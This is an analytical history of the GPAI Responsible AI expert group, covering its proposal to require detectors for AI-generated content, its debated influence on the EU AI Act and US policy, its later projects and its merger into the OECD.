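Their precedent was OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in stages between February and November 2019, while it and outside partners studied the risks. Classifiers detected GPT-2 texts of around 200 words with about 95% accuracy, but with as little as 74% accuracy when someone had adapted the model to a particular subject. OpenAI did not release later models in the same way.

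By October, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) had widened the rule to cover any foundation model intended for public use. In *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition*, they also changed the justification. In July they had argued that people have a general right to know whether a machine produced something. They now compared the rule to food labelling, which rests on consumers' needs in particular situations.

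They discussed three main methods of detection:

- **Classifiers** look for statistical differences between human and AI content. They need no help from the developer, but the differences shrink as models improve.
- **Watermarks** are hidden patterns that the generator adds. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the model uses the preceding word to divide its vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then slightly favours the green ones. If the two halves are equal, a 200-word human text should contain about 100 green words, give or take 7. A text with 150 almost certainly carries the watermark.
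- **Logs** are private records of everything a model has produced. A detector searches them for a close match, much as a plagiarism checker does.

The authors favoured paying more attention to logs. They wanted the law to require a reliable result without specifying a method, so that developers could switch methods as the technology changed.

### Evasion, false accusations and open models

Paraphrasing can defeat a watermark because it removes many of the green words, and changing one word can also change the colour of the next. Logs are better at detecting paraphrased text because a search can match meaning as well as exact wording, but the authors expected people to find ways around them too. They therefore said that a detector should be reliable "in the current adversarial context", meaning against the attacks known at the time.

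Under the original rule, a strict regulator would have to block every new language model if at some point no method could reliably detect AI-generated text. In *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (2024), Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues accepted that evaders might sometimes have the advantage. They welcomed the EU's softer requirement, which applies only as far as detection is technically feasible.

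Detectors also flag human writing as AI-generated. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 1,000, with a tool that catches 95% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 950 essays correctly and 90 wrongly, so about 9% of the students it flags will have done nothing wrong. The paper did not set a maximum error rate. It asked developers to focus on reducing false positives and to check whether these affected some groups more than others, and it suggested that a teacher respond to a flag by asking the student about the work.

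Mixed authorship makes detection harder. The authors did not want a detector to flag a person's own text after a chatbot had tidied it, so they suggested that the developer could leave out the watermark in such cases. But a student could have one chatbot write an essay and another tidy it, and the second might not detect that the draft was machine-written.

The most serious problem is openly released models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can remove the code that adds a watermark, and the developer can't log what a model produces on someone else's computer. In 2023 the authors hoped that licences and hard-to-remove code would help. A year later Knott and colleagues recommended regulation to prevent the open release of new frontier models. That would be a much bigger intervention than a detection rule, and it would burden researchers and small companies that have nothing to do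 with fake content. It also wouldn't affect models already in circulation.

Later results were more encouraging for models that companies control. In 2025, project members reported several in *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?* TrueMedia's tool for political images had been about 90% accurate during the 2024 US election campaign. Google DeepMind had detected up to 95% of the text it watermarked in a trial on its Gemini chatbot. A university could not work out from either figure how many innocent students a tool would accuse.

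OpenAI reportedly had a detector that was 99.9% effective on ChatGPT texts that were long enough, but had debated for two years whether to release it. In a survey by the company, nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it supported detection and a rival did not. If these reports are right, they support the paper's case for a rule that binds every company, because a company that acted alone could lose customers.

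### Did the proposal shape the EU AI Act?

Project members' claims of influence grew stronger over time. In July 2023 they wrote that a recent amendment by the European Parliament "appears to make reference" to the kind of detection mechanisms they wanted. By October, Knott and colleagues wrote that Parliament had made "some reference to our proposal". In 2024 they said the proposal and allied efforts had been influential in shaping new rules in the EU and the United States. In 2025 project members wrote that their argument "was incorporated into the EU's AI Act".

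The published report probably did not influence Parliament's amendments, since Parliament adopted them on 14 June 2023 and the July report cites them. The authors may have spoken to legislators earlier, but they do not describe doing so.

Influence on the final Act is more plausible, because negotiations continued after the summer. In October the authors asked for a requirement in the Act's binding articles as well as in its recitals, which explain the law's purpose. They suggested the transparency article as one possible place, and the final Act has such a requirement there, in Article 50(2). They also thanked Lucilla Sioli's group at the European Commission for useful discussions, so Commission officials working on AI knew of their ideas. Recital 133 includes logs among the possible methods, but that idea came from other researchers and officials could have found it elsewhere.

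The wording of Article 50(2) overlaps with the proposal but leaves out two of its main elements.

| | July 2023 proposal | Article 50(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | New state-of-the-art foundation models | AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text |
| Main duty | Demonstrate a reliable detector before release | Mark outputs in machine-readable form and make them detectable |
| Public tool | Free to everyone | No explicit requirement |
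| Limits | Required accuracy left open | Technical feasibility and cost; exemption for standard editing |

Many others were asking for similar measures. In 2022, China had required providers to mark AI-generated content. The Future of Life Institute had called for watermarking in an open letter in March 2023, and large AI companies promised the White House that July that they would watermark audio and images. The authors did not name any legislator who had used their proposal. They probably contributed to the discussion, but the evidence is not strong enough to say that their proposal was "incorporated".

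Under the Act, Article 50(2) was to apply from 2 August 2026, though in November 2025 the Commission proposed more time for systems already on the market. Experts convened by the Commission have been writing a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. In their first draft, in December 2025, they combined several marking methods and asked companies to offer a free detector or checking service. The draft is closer to the 2023 proposal than Article 50(2) is, but free detectors were a common idea by then.

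### The Senate hearing and Biden's order

The claim that the project influenced American policy rests on a sequence of events. On 25 July 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-authors of the detection proposal, testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Much of the discussion concerned identifying AI-generated content, according to Knott and colleagues. In October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered the same subject. Project members later wrote that the hearing had "furnished material" for the order.

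The White House had announced the companies' watermarking promises four days before the hearing, so the administration was already interested. The order also required much less than the project's members wanted. It directed the Commerce Department to review methods of labelling and detecting AI content and to write guidance, and it called for recommendations on how federal agencies should label AI output. It did not require companies to provide a detector before releasing a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending whatever influence the project had through it.

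### Bengio's later work on AI safety

Bengio's role in the group shrank as his public work on AI safety grew. By July 2023, he was no longer co-chair. That month the group published the detection report, which lists him as an invited specialist and the last of its 16 authors. He also co-wrote the two journal articles that followed.

After the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, Bengio became chair of the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks for governments. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The project resembles the IPCC-style panel that Canada and France had wanted in 2018. Bengio's years with GPAI gave him experience working with governments on AI.

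There is little sign, however, that the group led Bengio to AI safety. He has said that ChatGPT made him reconsider how soon AI could become dangerous. Four months before the detection report appeared, he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, which called for a governance system for AI and a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. There is clearer evidence that the wider debate about AI safety influenced the group's work, since the report cites the letter and describes its own proposal as one possible part of that governance system.

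## The last projects, the merger with the OECD and assessments of impact, 2023 to 2026

While the social media project turned to AI-generated content, the group began working more directly with people who build AI systems and officials who use them. It mentored developers, wrote a policy guide on gender equality and compared public registers of algorithms. Meanwhile, GPAI's members had to find a new arrangement for its secretariat, and the one they chose changed who could publish under the GPAI name.

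### Mentoring AI teams

The group's project Scaling Responsible AI Solutions dealt with the problems of expanding the use of AI systems. A system that works well in one place can fail when its developers move it to another. The new users may differ from the people in its training data, the law may be different, and a small team may not have the staff to keep checking the results. The OECD's *Responsible AI Working Group*, which summarises the 2024 reports, lists these among the problems of growth.

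The project offered teams three months of mentoring by GPAI experts, from June to August 2023. Applications closed on 27 May, according to *Join the Scaling RAI Solutions 2023 Challenge* (2023), a notice from New Zealand's operational research society (ORSNZ). Twenty-three teams applied and five finished. Each of the five picked its biggest obstacle to growing responsibly, worked with its mentors on applying responsible AI principles at a larger scale, and wrote a plan, according to CEIMIA's *2023 GPAI Summit project retrospective*.

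One of the five was ergoCub, an Italian project that develops humanoid robots and wearable sensors to protect workers from strain injuries. Researchers in a laboratory can ask each volunteer for permission to measure their movements. If the system expands to a factory with thousands of workers, the employer might use the same measurements to find out who is slow, and workers may not feel free to refuse. The team won an award at GPAI's New Delhi summit that December, before anyone could tell whether its plan would work.

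In 2024 CEIMIA and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public funder, extended the project to West Africa. Forty African mentors took part in ten hours of training, according to CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités* (2025). About 20 of them now lead the programme with the IDRC and a Kenyan think tank, the African Centre for Technology Studies.

The IDRC's support counts as uptake because a public body helped to continue one of the group's projects. But Canada was already paying for CEIMIA, so the support is weaker evidence than money from a government with no stake in the work. CEIMIA also described what the African teams had learned, rather than whether their systems became fairer or reached more people. The 18 applicants who didn't finish in 2023 would have made a rough comparison group, although better-run teams were probably more likely to finish.

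### Gender equality and diversity

The group and Mila began their gender project by reviewing research and existing initiatives and interviewing people from marginalised groups. They then consulted more than 200 people from over 50 countries. In November 2024 they published a report with 14 recommendations and a separate policy guide, both in English, French and Spanish.

The report's title refers to "substantive equality", an idea from law. Formal equality means applying the same rule to everyone, while substantive equality also requires looking at how the rule affects people in different situations. A recruitment tool that ignores gender meets the formal standard, but it will put many mothers at a disadvantage if it marks down applicants with career gaps. The project argued that AI systems often reproduce such inequalities, and that governments should therefore build equality into every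 stage of an AI system's life. The guide turns the recommendations into a phased plan, with a list of policy tools and practical examples.

Anita Anand, then president of Canada's Treasury Board, gave an opening speech at the launch in Montreal on 26 November. The Treasury Board sets the Canadian government's internal rules on automated decisions, so Anand was well placed to use the guide. CEIMIA listed the consultations, the two documents and the launch as the project's achievements, but did not name a government that had changed a policy because of the project.

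### Comparing registers of public algorithms

Governments use algorithms for tasks such as checking benefit claims, often without the people affected knowing. People can find out about them mainly through "reactive" transparency, where an agency releases information when a citizen requests it, or "proactive" transparency, where the agency publishes it without waiting for a request. Registers of public algorithms are proactive, and they can also save officials work by reducing individual requests, as the OECD's *Government automated decision making* points out.

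The group studied both kinds with GPAI's Data Governance group. According to GPAI's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, the project analysed 69 active registers from around the world in spring 2024. It then compared registers in Chile, the EU and the UK in more detail, looking for strengths, weaknesses and lessons for other governments. A final report gave governments decision trees and benchmarks for choosing among transparency tools.

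The Chilean case was not entirely independent, because the project's delivery partner, Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, also runs the Chilean register through its unit GobLab. GobLab's experience was probably useful, but a researcher from elsewhere might have been freer to criticise the register.

The best evidence of the project's uptake comes from the UK. In 2025 CEIMIA partnered with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to put the project's lessons into practice, according to CEIMIA's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*. The partners planned to write practical guidance, make the standard better known and improve the template that British public bodies use to describe their algorithms.

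In this case the group's work is directly linked to a government's, which is not true of most of its reports. But CEIMIA's account lists aims rather than finished changes. The UK had also published its standard in 2021, well before the project studied it, so the project could at most improve an existing policy.

### Colombia's CoronApp ruling

A 2025 ruling by Colombia's Constitutional Court resembles the other examples of uptake. It concerned CoronApp, the government's COVID-19 app, which people had downloaded about 13.5 million times by December 2020. In August 2020, a citizen, Juan Carlos Upegui Mejía, asked for the app's source code. The National Digital Agency refused, arguing that publication could expose personal data and that the app was still changing. Two lower courts sided with the agency.

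The Constitutional Court disagreed on 26 February 2025, finding in *Sentencia T-067 de 2025* that the authorities had violated Upegui's right to public information. The authorities had not shown that disclosure would cause a specific harm greater than its benefits, and they could have protected the personal data separately from the code. The Court ordered them to disclose the code, according to *Algorithmic transparency*, a summary by the Colombian law firm OlarteMoure. The Court also told the state to make more information available about the algorithms it uses.

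Two oversight bodies, the Procuraduría General de la Nación and the Defensoría del Pueblo, followed this up on 30 September with a joint directive, *Estándares sobre transparencia algorítmica para los sistemas algorítmicos utilizados por el Estado* (2025). Public bodies must now publish information about their algorithmic systems, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. When someone asks for source code, the public body must either supply it or explain it.

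The group may have influenced the ruling, but without a citation or an account from someone involved, the timing and the shared subject are not enough to show that it did. The project's first report came out in May 2024, nine months before the ruling, and one of the project's leaders, Juan David Gutiérrez, is a professor in Bogotá. However, Upegui brought the case more than three years before that report, and the Court's summary of its decision relies on Colombian law and does not mention GPAI.

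The evidence of influence on civil society is firmer. *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool* (2026), by the Latin American digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, cites the project's first report. CEIMIA reported a pilot with Uruguay's digital government agency, but the pilot tested a guide to sharing government data for AI, which was not one of the group's projects.

### Smaller projects

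The procurement sandbox was meant to let governments test ways of buying AI responsibly. Its team reviewed existing guidance in 2023 and planned a trial with a government in 2024, according to IndiaAI's *Leveraging AI Potential By Ensuring Adoption of Responsible AI*, but the OECD's list of the group's 2024 projects does not include the sandbox. The digital ecosystems project collected case studies of communities using technology to solve their own problems, and had produced a first report and ideas for further research by late 2024. According to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report 2023* (2023), work across the groups on generative AI safety began with a request from US officials for a quick analysis, which led the experts' chair to call the groups' leaders together in January 2023.

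### The merger

GPAI's secretariat was at the OECD under an agreement between Canada, France and the OECD that ran until December 2023. GPAI's members spent part of that year negotiating a replacement but could not agree on one, according to a concept note on GPAI's future (GPAI, 2024). They extended the old arrangement to 30 June 2024, and a working group that began with 18 members met five times to find a lasting solution.

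The working group offered two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's AI work and keep the GPAI name. On 7 March the Executive Council chose the merger. Members then spent over three months on the details, including the role of the centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo. The Executive Council approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers two days to object, with silence counting as consent. The merger took effect on 1 July.

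The integrated partnership started with 44 members, all with equal standing whether or not they belonged to the OECD. Members that did not already contribute to the OECD's core budget would pay €20,000 a year, down from the €54,000 that members had been paying for GPAI's secretariat.

The main change for the experts is that a new Plenary of all the member governments must approve by consensus anything that carries the GPAI name. Experts and centres can still work on their own ideas, but they have to publish that work under a separate "affiliated" brand.

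| | Before the merger | GPAI brand now | Affiliated brand now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of projects | Governments approve a yearly list | Governments approve the programme | Experts and centres propose; governments have three weeks to comment |
| Approval of the text | None by governments | Consensus of all members | None by governments |
| Money | Mostly the centres and their partners | OECD budget and members' fees | The centres and their partners |

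Under the new rule, a reader can take a GPAI report as something governments have accepted, though it still doesn't bind them. The drawback is that any member can block a text. For example, the group's 2023 proposal to require a detector for every new foundation model might not have passed, since the United States and several other members had no such law and might not have wanted one.

The group's own last reports came out in November 2024, after the merger but under the old rules. They carry GPAI's name and a disclaimer that they were "not subject to approval by GPAI and OECD members" and should not be taken as members' positions. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (GPAI, 2024) explains that the group had planned the work before the merger. *Scaling Responsible AI Solutions* (Howson, 2024), the second report on scaling, adds that the group itself had agreed to make the report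 public. Under the new rules, the Plenary would make that decision.

### What remains of the group

The group has probably ceased to exist as a separate body, although the OECD gives no date for its end. The merger plan combined GPAI's experts with the OECD's network and called for a review of overlapping groups. In mid-2026, the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* listed 46 member countries plus the EU, and over 500 experts in working groups that follow GPAI's common programme. It does not mention the Responsible AI group, whose reports the OECD keeps in an archive.

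CEIMIA has continued to operate and now works with Inria in Paris and NICT, a Japanese research institute, on practical projects under the affiliated brand. Some of these projects build on the group's work. The three centres develop project ideas at a yearly workshop with governments and experts. CEIMIA led the organisation of the fourth workshop, held in Brazil on 19 and 20 May 2026 at the invitation of the country's science ministry. Participants discussed AI literacy, international cooperation, control over data, and cultural and linguistic diversity in AI models, according to CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026).

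The workshop drew 75 people from more than 15 countries, compared with 140 people from 36 countries at the previous one, in Tokyo in May 2025. One smaller meeting does not establish a decline, and travel costs may explain some of the difference.

CEIMIA also plans to align its work with Canada's national AI strategy, which it welcomed in a statement in June (CEIMIA, 2026). This makes sense because the centre depends on Canadian funding, but other members had already worried that Canada and France had too much control over GPAI's work.

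### The Brookings critique

Brookings made that complaint in its September 2024 commentary on GPAI. Because the centres in Montreal and Paris organised nearly all the experts' work, other governments felt little ownership of it. Funding was also unstable because GPAI had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small or voluntary, and the uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover. Brookings estimated that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

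The most serious problem, according to Brookings, was disagreement over the mission. Many experts thought they had joined to recommend policies. Governments, including the United States and some large European countries, wanted practical tools for carrying out policies they had made elsewhere. Brookings said this frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs".

The group's record partly supports this. Its early reports on climate and drug discovery consisted mostly of policy recommendations, and few government actions can be traced to them. The work that attracted government partners, such as the British algorithm template, was more practical.

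Brookings overstated the funding problem when it wrote that foreign governments could hardly give money to the centres. CEIMIA lists about C$5.7 million from the UK and C$1.5 million from Singapore. However, C$5.1 million of this went to the Data Governance group's projects on privacy technology, data justice and data trusts. The Responsible AI group received C$2.1 million, all from the UK and all for its net-zero data catalogue.

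The criticism that GPAI produced few useful outputs is harder to assess, because Brookings did not review GPAI's reports individually. It compared them with the OECD's products, such as its definition of AI. That definition is a high standard, because the EU adopted a very similar one in the AI Act, as anyone can check by comparing the two texts. Brookings was also confident that the OECD would fix GPAI's problems, but it wrote less than three months after the merger, when there was little evidence either way.

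### How the experts measured impact

GPAI's experts gave a more favourable account in their 2022 annual report. They defined a project's impact as what it had delivered, plus its contribution to GPAI's priorities and to the UN goals. By this standard, almost any finished project has an impact. The definition is also partly circular, because governments had already approved the projects for fitting GPAI's priorities.

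The same report suggests that the experts knew they needed more from governments. Their first recommendation was that members "adopt" projects by joining the steering groups or helping to expand the work. They gave four examples of successful cooperation, but the only governments involved were the UK, in three, and Singapore, in one. Only one of the four, the net-zero data catalogue, came from the Responsible AI group. Joanna Shields, who chaired the experts, urged GPAI to trust and listen to them, which fits Brookings' description of experts and governments at odds.

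The group held a workshop on impact indicators in March 2023, more than two years after its first report. By 2024 CEIMIA was measuring the adoption of results as well as their contribution to knowledge and training, according to its *Activity Report*. A year later CEIMIA reported that more than 60 organisations had tested or adopted results from its projects since 2021.

This is a better measure than counting reports, but the figure is hard to interpret. It combines testing with adoption, so an organisation that tried a tool once and dropped it could count as much as a ministry that changed its rules. It also covers the Data Governance group and CEIMIA's own projects, and does not separate governments from companies or universities.

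The evidence is more specific for the net-zero data catalogue, which became an open platform called Weave. Weave has over two billion rows of smart-meter data from more than two million British homes, which researchers can use to study local electricity demand. People in over 40 countries have downloaded data from it, and participants used it at a hackathon in the British prime minister's office. CEIMIA has not reported any reduction in emissions.
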